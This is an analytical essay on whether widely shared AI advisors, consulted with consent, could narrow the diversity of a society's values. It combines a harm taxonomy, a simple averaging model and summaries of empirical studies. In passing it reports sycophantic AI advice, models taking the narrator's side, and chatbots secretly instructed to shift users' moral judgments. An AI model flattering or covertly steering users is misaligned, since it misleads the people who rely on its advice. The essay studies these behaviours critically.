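# Consented AI influence and collective harm to the diversity of values

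## The problem and the terms it needs

Consented AI influence is the effect an AI system has on the opinions and choices of people who chose to consult it, knew it was an AI and were content with what they got. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether such influence can harm a society even when every user is treated well. If very many people take advice on how to live from the same few systems, their views may grow more alike, and the society may lose some of its range of values even though nobody lied, threatened or broke a promise.

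### The running case

Suppose that a million people face the same choice in the same year. Each has been offered a good job abroad and has an ageing parent who needs more and more care. They approach the choice in very different ways. Some learned as children that a son or daughter belongs at the parent's side, whatever the sacrifice. Some think their parents raised them so that they could leave. Others would pray, ask their siblings, or compare the options in a spreadsheet.

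All of them choose to ask the same AI system how to weigh caring for a parent against taking a job abroad. They know it is a machine, and they could have asked a sister or a priest instead. The advice is careful and covers paid care, a trial period abroad, a frank talk with the parent and what the user might regret in ten years. The users are glad of it, and a thoughtful stranger who read any one of the conversations would find nothing to object to.

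After the conversations, fewer of the million people hold that duty to a parent settles the matter, and fewer hold that it counts for nothing. More hold a view in between, and they express it in much the same words. The case stipulates this result, and we would need evidence to know whether real conversations produce it.

### The claim in four steps

The argument that something has gone wrong here has four steps:

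1. Each person freely chose to consult the advisor and knew what it was.
2. Neither the advisor nor the company behind it wronged any of them.
3. Taken together, the million now differ less in what they value than they did before.
4. This narrowing is a loss to everyone in the society, including people who never asked the advisor anything.

Whether users chose freely and whether people's values became less diverse are factual questions. Researchers can find out what users knew and what alternatives they had, and can measure whether people's positions have converged. Measurement can't settle the moral claims that no one was wronged and that something was lost.

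The two overlap somewhat. How good a person's alternatives must be before a choice counts as free is partly a moral question. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Nobody forced them, but their consent is weaker than that of someone who has a good doctor and a wise relative to ask. The claim of a loss also has factual parts, such as whether people in a more uniform society have fewer examples to learn from when their own way of life fails them.

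A critic can reject one step of the argument and accept the rest. One critic may grant that values have narrowed but deny that this is bad. Disagreement about whether small children should work in mines, for example, has almost disappeared in many countries, and few people regret that. Another may value a diverse society but doubt that chatbots are affecting its diversity. A third may accept the loss but conclude that someone was wronged, perhaps the neighbours, who never consented to anything.

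### Shared advisors, spread and pluralism

A *shared advisor* is an AI system, or a few similar ones, that a large part of a population consults on what to do or value. Similarity matters as much as popularity, since a million people with a million different confidants would have no common source of advice. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) traced the similarity to alignment, the process by which developers fit a model to human values or preferences. Developers mostly did this once for everybody, typically using feedback from fewer than 100 people, so all users met the same "shared defaults". Writing in May 2024, when ChatGPT had only recently gained a memory of past conversations, Kirk and her co-authors examined models tailored to each user as a way to respect different values, but warned that tailoring could also split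 a society into echo chambers. The running case concerns the opposite danger, sameness.

*Value homogenization* is a fall in the variety of values held across a population, whichever direction the average moves. *Spread* measures that variety by how far people's positions differ from one another. The usual statistic for spread is the standard deviation. To calculate it, we square each person's distance from the average, take the mean of those squares, and then take the square root. As an example, we can place five of the million people on a scale from 0 (the parent always comes first) to 100 (the job always comes first).

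| | Positions of the five | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
| After advice that draws them together | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14.1 |
| After advice that moves them all towards the job | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 28.3 |

A pollster who looked only at averages would miss the halved spread and would warn about the uniform shift towards the job. An advisor with a slant can shift a population's average without making people more alike. Even an advisor with no slant can make people more alike while the average stays the same.

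*Pluralism* is the lasting presence in one society of different, seriously held views of how to live. On one street, for example, one family might keep the Sabbath, another might give every weekend to the football club, and a couple might have left their careers to grow vegetables. Each household sincerely holds its view, and the children on the street grow up seeing all of them. Spread is only a rough measure of pluralism, because people who answered a questionnaire at random would show a large spread but no pluralism.

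### Costs that nobody chose

An *externality* is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on other people and that the chooser does not take into account. For example, a man who burns damp wood in his stove warms his own house, but the smoke drifts into the house next door.

A *collective-action problem* is a situation in which each person does best by acting one way, but everyone is worse off when all act that way. At a concert, for example, one person stands to see better, so the people behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with no better view than before. Anyone who sat down alone would be even worse off.

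A *public good* is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, including those who paid nothing towards it, and it does not get dimmer as more people use its light.

In the case of the million users, the argument is that a variety of lived values resembles the street lamp. Each consultation reduces that variety very slightly, and no user has reason to consider so small a loss when deciding whether to ask. The comparison is contestable because variety in values has drawbacks, while a street lamp has hardly any.

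We need two more terms to distinguish being worse off from having a complaint against someone. A *setback* is a worsening of someone's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong. For example, a baker suffers a setback when a better baker opens across the road. *Wronging* is violating a claim that a particular person holds and has not waived. If a colleague takes your bicycle without asking and returns it undamaged an hour later, she has wronged you, although you are no worse off. If you had told her she could take it whenever she liked, she would not have wronged anyone by taking it.

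So setbacks and wrongs can each occur without the other, and the running case depends on this distinction. Each user's consent, like the standing offer of the bicycle, waives only that user's own claims. If the users' neighbours have a claim to live in a varied society, the consent of a million users does not waive it.

### Smuha's three kinds of harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha has given the most useful classification of such harms. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a "wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest", and then sorts harms by whose interest is affected.

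Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. A person whom the system treats unfairly suffers *individual harm*. All the people it treats this way, who may be strangers to one another, suffer what Smuha calls *collective harm*, which is only the sum of their individual harms. Everybody also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whatever their own skin colour and whether or not the system ever scanned them. Damage to that interest is *societal harm*, which goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals.

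From here on, *collective harm* means what Smuha calls societal harm, a setback to an interest that people share as members of a society. Such a harm is more than a sum of separate injuries. What she calls "collective harm" is referred to here as a sum of individual harms. The term "individual harm" is unchanged.

| Smuha's word | What it covers | Word used from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Individual harm | Damage to one person's interest | Individual harm |
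| Collective harm | The total of such damage across a group | Sum of individual harms |
| Societal harm | Damage to an interest of society at large | Collective harm |

A second difference is that Smuha includes wrongfulness in the definition of harm, so on her wording the narrowing in the running case would count as harm only if it wronged society as such. The definition of collective harm above uses the word "setback" to leave open whether the narrowing wrongs society.

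Much of what Smuha observes about societal harm fits the running case. Such harm tends to appear late, and it typically comes from a widespread and repeated practice, even though a single use would have been harmless. But in all three of her examples, which are facial recognition, the manipulation of voters and the use of AI in public decisions, some individual is harmed too, and usually has a legal right that protects against that harm. In the running case, no individual is harmed. She comes closest to this case when she remarks that even if a person reads, understands and accepts the terms for the use of their personal data, their consent doesn't protect other people whom the later use of the data indirectly hurts.

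### Deception, manipulation and coercion

Small changes to the running case would give a user a complaint of her own. If the company presented the advisor as a human counsellor, or the advisor invented a shortage of care homes, that would be *deception*. If a recruitment agency paid the company to have the advisor exploit each user's ambition or guilt without the user noticing, that would be *covert manipulation*. Smuha's example of voter manipulation, the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, also fits this category, since campaigners used psychological profiles to target people and shape their political opinions. If an employer threatened to dismiss staff who did not follow the advisor's answer, that would be *coercion*.

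In each of these variants, a particular person can say what somebody did to her without mentioning the other 999,999 people. Large-scale deception and manipulation may well narrow a society's values too, in which case there is a collective harm in addition to the wrong done to each person. The running case leaves out deception and manipulation so that we can consider the narrowing on its own. If the narrowing is still a loss in that case, more honesty towards users will not fix it.

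Poor advice is also a separate problem. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. A chatbot that flatters a user into a rash decision has served that user badly. Developers can work on that, and Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The running case assumes that this work has succeeded. Better advice would do nothing to stop values from narrowing and might speed it up, since people have more reason to follow good advice than bad.

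Some real cases will be borderline. An AI advisor may favour one answer without anybody having planned it, and a user who knows she is consulting an AI may not know that it favours that answer. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word, since nobody set out to steer her, but she did not agree to all of the influence the advisor had on her.

### How many people ask

The million in the running case is modest. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had claimed 1.2 billion in September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

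Most of that use has nothing to do with how to live. The clearest figure for advice comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. One adult in ten, or roughly 25 million people, used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in five used them for medical advice. The survey also suggests that users share only a few advisors, since 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, while no other chatbot reached 20%.

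Unlike Pew, which counted people, Anthropic counted conversations. In a sample from March and April 2026, about 6% of conversations with Claude sought personal guidance, which Anthropic defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. The share of users who ever ask for guidance must be higher, because such a count would usually miss someone who asks only occasionally. People asked questions close to the running case, such as whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. Career questions made up 26% of the guidance conversations.

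Many also say that they do what the chatbot suggests. The South Korean journalist 김 (2026) reported in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* that 70% of 1,110 young job seekers polled had confided a worry to a generative AI system, and that 76% of those said they had acted on its advice. These are self-reports from one age group in one country, and they don't show what the same people would have done without the advice. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its own data, since transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the user would have asked instead. Following advice also does not by itself make people alike, because a million people could all do as the advisor suggested and stay as different as they were if it suggested different things to different people.

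## How separate conversations can narrow the range of values

Whether a million separate conversations make people's values more alike depends on how similar the advice is and how much weight each person gives it. Simple arithmetic shows how the two combine. The evidence on both comes mostly from experiments rather than from people who asked their own questions.

### The same advice for everyone

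Consider a scale of family duty from 0 to 10, where 0 means that the parent's needs count for nothing in the decision about the job abroad and 10 means that they settle it. A person starts at position x and hears advice that amounts to position a. She gives the advice a weight w, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she adopts it completely). Her new position is a weighted average:

new position = (1 − w)x + wa

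Suppose the million people average 5 with a spread of 2, the advisor's answer to everyone amounts to 5, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.2. A woman at 8 moves to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. She still believes she owes her mother a great deal, and she might well tell a friend that the conversation changed little.

A man at 2 moves to 2.6. He and the woman were 6 points apart and are now 4.8 apart, a fifth closer. The same happens to every other pair among the million, because the advice cancels out when we subtract one person's new position from another's. The spread is therefore multiplied by (1 − w), falling from 2 to 1.6.

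The advice does not have to be moderate to narrow the spread. If the advisor told everyone 8, the average would rise from 5 to 5.6 and the spread would still fall to 1.6.

The effect is strongest among people with unusual views. The table is based on the assumptions that positions follow a normal curve, with most people near the average and few far from it, and that each later conversation moves people as much as the first did. The second assumption probably overstates the effect, since hearing the same advice again is likely to move people less.

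| Conversations | Woman who began at 8 | Spread | People above 9, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 22,800 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 890 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 47 |

After one conversation, the share of people above 9 has fallen from 2.3% to 0.6%, although nobody on the scale has moved by more than a point. The remaining 0.6% is partly an artefact of the normal curve, which extends past 10, where those people began. On a scale that stops at 10, someone at the top would move to 9, leaving nobody above it.

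In a real society, bereavements, marriages, religious conversions and new generations would weaken the effect by continually adding variety. If they add variation with a standard deviation of 0.6 between one conversation and the next, the spread settles at 1, and if they add 1.2, it stays at 2.

Many people also never ask. If a random tenth of the population, about the share Pew found, took the advice and the rest never heard it, the spread would fall only from 2 to 1.96.

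The tenth of people who ask are also unlikely to be a random sample. A daughter who is certain that she should be at her mother's side has no question to ask a chatbot. If only people within 2 points of the middle ask, the spread falls to 1.93 and the number of people above 9 doesn't change.

### Advice that varies with the user

Real advisors do not tell everyone the same thing. To allow for this, we need the variance, which is the square of the spread. If σ² is the variance of people's positions before the advice, the variance afterwards is

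(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ² + 2w(1 − w)c

Here τ² is the variance of the advice, and c is the covariance between the advice and the users' own positions. The covariance is positive if people who start high on the scale tend to get advice that is also high, and zero if the advice is unrelated to the user's views. The next table keeps the starting spread of 2 and the weight of 0.2.

| What each user hears | τ | c | New spread |
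|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer as everyone else | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Answers as varied as the users, handed out at random | 2 | 0 | 1.65 |
| An answer halfway between the average and her own view | 1 | 2 | 1.80 |
| The view of a fairly like-minded friend | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |
| Her own view | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Her own view, exaggerated by half | 3 | 6 | 2.20 |

An advisor that mirrors its users leaves the spread of their values unchanged, and one that exaggerates their views widens it. The echo chambers that Kirk and her co-authors feared correspond to the second case. The argument for narrowing therefore fails if advice is personalized closely enough to users' values.

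Varying the answers does very little to preserve the spread of users' values if the answers are handed out at random. Even when the answers are as diverse as the users, the spread falls from 2 to 1.65, almost as far as it would if everyone got the same answer. Random answers would need a spread of 6 to keep it at 2, which is impossible because the largest spread on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5.

Personalization must also concern values. An advisor may remember one user's salary, another's city and the diagnosis of a third user's mother, and produce three very different plans. If all three plans give duty and career the same relative weight, they count as the same advice here.

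Advice from a like-minded friend is a fairer comparison than no advice, since most people with a hard decision would have talked to somebody. The table uses an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between friends' views. With that figure, replacing friends with a single shared advisor reduces the spread from 1.83 to 1.60, which is a little over half of the total fall from 2.

### How alike the answers are

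The broadest evidence on sameness concerns facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated each model's effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety.

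The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top results of a Google search. Search was at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and gives 18.7% as how much less varied GPT-5 was.

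Variety rose substantially over three years in most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested, so these results do not show models becoming steadily more uniform. Variety rose further when a model could draw on web pages, but larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Even a wide choice of facts about dementia care would not settle how much a son owes his mother.

Researchers disagree about how alike models are on questions with no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a model given the same open-ended request 50 times tends to repeat itself, and that different models produce very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same question look similar because they share a topic and a form. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs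 of answers expressing different ideas still passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a shared topic and form do not explain all of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the original paper had no human answers for comparison. A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provided that comparison. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers from different people scored 0.657 on average, answers from different models 0.750, and repeated answers from one model 0.857. The single-model score matters most for a shared advisor, because most people hear from many humans but consult the same chatbot.

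This sameness comes partly from defaults. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river, but the rest contained dozens of rarer images, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. A user with an ailing mother has no reason to ask for an unusual answer, so she will usually get the default.

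The best evidence on moral advice comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. One poster could afford to help pay for his brother's graduate school but had two children, and asked whether he could refuse. Some commenters thought he owed more to his children, while others thought that family comes first. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took 1,618 such dilemmas and collected as many verdicts from language models as people had given.

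The models matched people well where people agreed, but often gave one verdict nearly every time where people were split almost evenly. Even for a panel of different models, the share of verdicts approving of the poster's behaviour differed from the human share by about 30 percentage points. Few people need help with a dilemma that everyone would settle the same way, so the models sounded most uniform on the questions where advice matters most.

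The models' reasons were narrow too. Their ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while the ten most frequent human values made up 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists, so the models were using common values and leaving out the rarer ones. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Reddit commenters are hardly representative of any society, but they disagreed in ways that the models did not reproduce.

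Russo and colleagues partly closed the gap by prompting the models with values people tend to raise on the topic, which increased the diversity of values by 13.1%. But these values came from the forum and weren't chosen to fit the person asking. In the averaging formula, this raises τ² and leaves c at zero, so it would do little to preserve the spread of users' positions. It might still show them more reasons.

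A model might reflect a country's outlook when asked a question in that country's language, which would provide some personalization without anyone having planned it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions from two international surveys about whether things like divorce, euthanasia and fare dodging can be justified, in the languages the surveys had used in each country.

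The model's answers varied with the language, but they placed rich Western democracies and other countries closer together than the surveys did. Differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern also depended on the subject. The model's answers condemned bribery and fare dodging almost everywhere, but on political violence they differed more between countries than people's answers did. These results come from one older model, but they suggest that answering in a user's language is not enough to preserve her country's values.

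Some evidence also suggests that advice favours the person asking. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models kept to their verdicts when superficial details of a dilemma changed, but often changed their verdicts when the story was told from another person's point of view. Russo and colleagues rewrote the Reddit posts in their study partly because models tend to take the narrator's side, so their results may overstate how uniform advice is in ordinary use. If a daughter who wants to leave and a daughter who wants to stay are both told they are right, c is positive and their views stay apart.

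This complicates the case for better advice. If an honest advisor replaces flattery with the same balanced answer for everyone, c falls and the narrowing gets stronger. An advisor could avoid both flattery and narrowing by taking a user's values seriously while disagreeing with her about the facts or about what those values require. Researchers would need to record users' values before the conversation and compare them with the advice each user received to find out whether any chatbot does this.

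### How far one conversation moves a person

The weight of 0.2 in the example comes from research on human advice. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically give others' advice a weight of only 20% to 30% in their own judgments. In the paper's own experiment, participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and then read a language model's arguments against their answers. Afterward, 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other.

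*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines how AI advice changes people's answers to everyday moral conflicts. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. British participants rated what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), received advice from an AI and answered again. In an experiment with 490 people, answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction.

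A further experiment with 663 people gives a rough estimate of w. The advice recommended the selfish option, at −50. Among people who received either good reasons or no reasons, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9. They moved 8.4 of the 75.3 points between their first answer and the advice, so w is about 0.11. Every group received advice, so part of the movement may have come from answering the same question twice.

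With a weight of 0.11, one conversation would reduce the spread from 2 to 1.78. Halving the spread would take about six conversations, compared with about three at a weight of 0.2.

Landes and colleagues also found that a bare recommendation persuaded people as much as one with good reasons. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient, pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Participants seem to have checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then deferred to it. Such deference tends to make people's views converge, because they all move towards the same verdict when they might have reached different conclusions by weighing the reasons themselves.

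Under the averaging formula with a weight of 0.11, the standard deviation of the answers should have fallen from 31.5 to 28, but in the experiment it rose to 34.8. The most likely explanation is that some people changed their answers a lot while many hardly changed theirs. If one person in nine had adopted the advice completely and everyone else had ignored it, the average would have shifted just as much, but the standard deviation would have risen to 38, because those who adopted the advice would have ended up far from everyone else.

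In the running example, where the advice lies in the middle of people's views, all-or-nothing responses would still narrow the spread, but less than if everyone moved partway. If one person in five adopted the advisor's 5 and the others didn't move, the spread would fall to 1.79 instead of 1.6, and the share above 9 would fall only from 2.3% to 1.8%. So the average weight people give to advice is not enough to predict how much a group will converge.

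Advice can change a person's general outlook as well as a single verdict. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to chatbots built around a moral principle. Compared with a control group, users of a chatbot that stressed duties moved 0.77 standard deviations towards judging by duty, and users of one that stressed good outcomes moved 0.67 towards judging by outcomes. These shifts are large, but the chatbots had a clear moral line, which a commercial advisor may not have.

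In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes last. They asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes about each of four acts. The chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.

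Ratings that began above 5 and those that began below 5 both moved as the researchers intended. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the higher ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 of them who had also given ratings below 5, those ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

The result resembles the narrowing in the running case, but the researchers built it in by secretly instructing the chatbot to draw everyone towards the middle. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to such influence. It does not show what happens when people knowingly accept advice, because the participants did not know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

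The control conversations produced no significant change on average, but they were about subjects such as cats and dogs, so they do not show what open and neutral moral advice would have done. Some of the lasting change may not have come from persuasion. Control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen by the follow-up, as unusually high ratings tend to do when people answer again. Teng and colleagues argue that this does not explain their result, because the ratings moved immediately after the persuasive conversations and the change lasted.

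### People who never asked

A shared advisor might also affect people who do not use it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that people match the tone and language of those they talk to, so anyone who deals with AI-generated text may be influenced by it. They add that developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which could pass the same patterns on to future users. Their point about non-users concerns language, and extending it to values would need separate evidence.

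In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose a related hypothesis, still to be tested, about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Friends and relatives already pass on the influence of people we have never met, and they could pass on a chatbot's influence in the same way.

In the running case, social pressure could cause some of this narrowing. Suppose a woman has never used a chatbot and is certain that she should stay with her father. Her brother, her colleague and her neighbour have all consulted the advisor, and each now tells her there is a balance to strike. She may start to feel that she needs to defend her certainty, or she may hold to her view more firmly, much as Landes's participants moved away from advice they found absurd.

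The averaging formula gives a rough estimate of the effect if she and others like her do listen. Suppose each non-user gives a weight of 0.2 to one fairly like-minded friend, as in the earlier table. The non-users' spread falls from 2 to 1.83 if the friends have not consulted the advisor, and to 1.78 if they have all consulted it once. The advisor's indirect effect on non-users is therefore a further fall of about 3%.

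## What has been measured across whole groups of people

The averaging formula predicts that a shared advisor narrows the spread, but only if people get similar advice and most of them give it some weight. A direct test has to compare a whole group's opinions, choices or writing with and without AI. Researchers have run several such tests, with conflicting results. In the largest opinion experiment, conversations with chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together.

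### Opinions before and after a conversation

For that experiment, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026, *DeliberationBench*) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10. One proposal was that the government should pay for college at public universities for students who can't afford it. Three quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six leading models, for about ten minutes on average. The rest chatted about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

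The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Organizers recorded the citizens' opinions before and after, so the polls provided a human comparison for the chatbots.

Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. These figures count movement in either direction, so they do not measure shifts in the group's average opinion. If one person's answer rises by a point and another's falls by a point, the figure is 1 although the group's average has not moved. Some of the movement is probably due to people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

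The standard deviation of the answers rose by 0.11 on the political questions and by 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03).

The rise in spread is weak evidence that chatbots drive people's opinions apart. It was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared answers before and after the conversations, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The result still poses a problem for the expectation that chatbots narrow the range of opinion, because people's views did not converge even though the six models affected them in very similar ways.

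The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Uneven responses could also explain the wider spread, as they probably did in the experiment by Landes and colleagues.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found movement in the opposite direction. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to save or what to predict a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either ordinary or instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

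The researchers measured the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together, reducing the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The more flattering chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and with it the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

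Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would push the two sides apart. Instead, the two sides converged, and they did so no less on decisions with a moral aspect than on the others.

Conlon and Schwardmann note that the gap between two camps differs from the overall spread of opinions. If half the people lean each way and opinions within each camp stay as varied as before, a fall in the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 reduces the overall standard deviation by only about 5%. If opinions within each camp instead became about 6.5% more spread out, the overall spread would not fall.

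People's answers also converged partly because they learned. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, and the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on those. If two people miscalculate a tax bill in opposite directions and then correct their mistakes, their answers converge even though their values haven't changed.

The two experiments' results may differ because people had firmer opinions on the topics in one than in the other. Many Americans already have views on climate policy or college tuition, but few have a settled opinion on how many hours to spend training each of two imaginary horses, which was another of the tasks. If so, a shared advisor would most influence people who are undecided. In the running case, it would make the views of people who had never thought much about their duty to a parent more alike, and have less effect on those who had.

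An AI advisor's position can also move towards the user's. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people debated a motion with a chatbot that argued the other side. Their opinions moved only 0.12 points more than those of a control group that read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stated position moved 1.2 points towards the person's side. An advisor that gives way like this ends up mirroring its users, which leaves the spread of their views unchanged.

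### What people choose and what agents choose for them

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own choices with those of AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalized agent had a description of her.

The first study used about 110,000 decisions by 1,000 American users to follow Facebook pages. The researchers paired pages that a user already followed and asked GPT-4o which one she should follow next. The personalized agent knew her age, her gender, ten other pages she followed and a summary of her posts. Both agents favored the more popular page, but the generic agent favored it more strongly.

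Nobody had asked the users in this comparison to choose between the two pages, so the researchers picked one of each pair at random to stand in for a human choice. The study therefore shows that the agents favoured popular pages among a person's interests, but it does not show that the person would have chosen differently.

A second study fixed this problem. In it, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, one of 150 films, one of 150 books and one of 150 podcasts, making 12,097 choices in total. The agents chose from the same catalogues, and the personalized agent had a 20-line summary based on the person's past conversations with ChatGPT.

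The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between the agents' picks and the human choices. A minus sign means the agent's picks were less unusual or less varied. Psychological variety was meant to measure how far a person's picks appealed to different kinds of people.

| | Facebook pages, generic agent | Facebook pages, personalized agent | Films, books and podcasts, generic agent | Films, books and podcasts, personalized agent |
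|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the picks were | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics for one person | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological variety for one person | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The −2.20 is a very large effect, but the design makes it almost inevitable, because an agent that has no information about its users has no basis for picking different films for different people. When the agent's picks were personalized, they were more unusual than the person's own, and this reversal is more informative than the size of the original effect.

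However, the personalized agent did not necessarily preserve people's individuality. People with unusual taste were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks from their agents. The exception was an agent that had seen the person's choices from the same catalogue. It reflected differences between people better, but its picks were less unusual and less varied than those of an agent with only the general summary.

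Personalized agents also tended to narrow the range of things each person encountered. A society could keep its variety while each member saw less of it. In the running case, the daughter who believes in duty and the son who believes in leaving would still disagree, but each would have fewer chances to come across the other's view.

Choosing for someone also differs from advising her. In Matz and colleagues' second study, some participants made their own choices from the catalogue, which they saw in a random order, a generic order set by ChatGPT, or an order ChatGPT had suited to them. The order had almost no effect on how unusual or varied their choices were. The effects were large only when the agent made the decision. A person who asks how to weigh her mother's needs against a job still decides for herself, so she is closer to the participants who browsed a sorted list, although a conversation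 is likely to influence her more than a list does.

### What people write

AI can also change how varied a debate looks. For *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) ran an experiment with 465 people in India and the United States. Of these, 234 wrote comments in online discussions about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be constructive. Another 51 people wrote two comments each and revised them with GPT-4, using their own instructions. This produced 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

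The researchers labelled the values in each comment using a standard list of ten basic human values. Conservative values, such as tradition and security, became less common in the rewritten versions. Benevolence and universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for everyone, became more common. The overall difference was small (φ = 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no difference).

GPT-4 often changed the writer's position as well. One American wrote that Islam was prone to violence, and GPT-4's version urged readers to separate extremists from the wider community. When 180 other people compared the two versions, those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam tended to find the originals closer to their own values, while supporters preferred the rewritten versions.

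The instructions partly explain this. Shahid and colleagues told GPT-4 that constructive comments are "balanced" and promote understanding, which would be expected to produce milder positions. But they also told it which side the writer was on, and it still made some opponents look like supporters.

The study measured values in text, and a person who posts a gentler comment may not have changed her mind. But other people can learn about her outlook only from what she says or does, so if everyone's comments went through the same rewriting, readers would see less disagreement than there was. The study also counted how often each value appeared, which can show a shift from some values to others without showing that the total variety fell.

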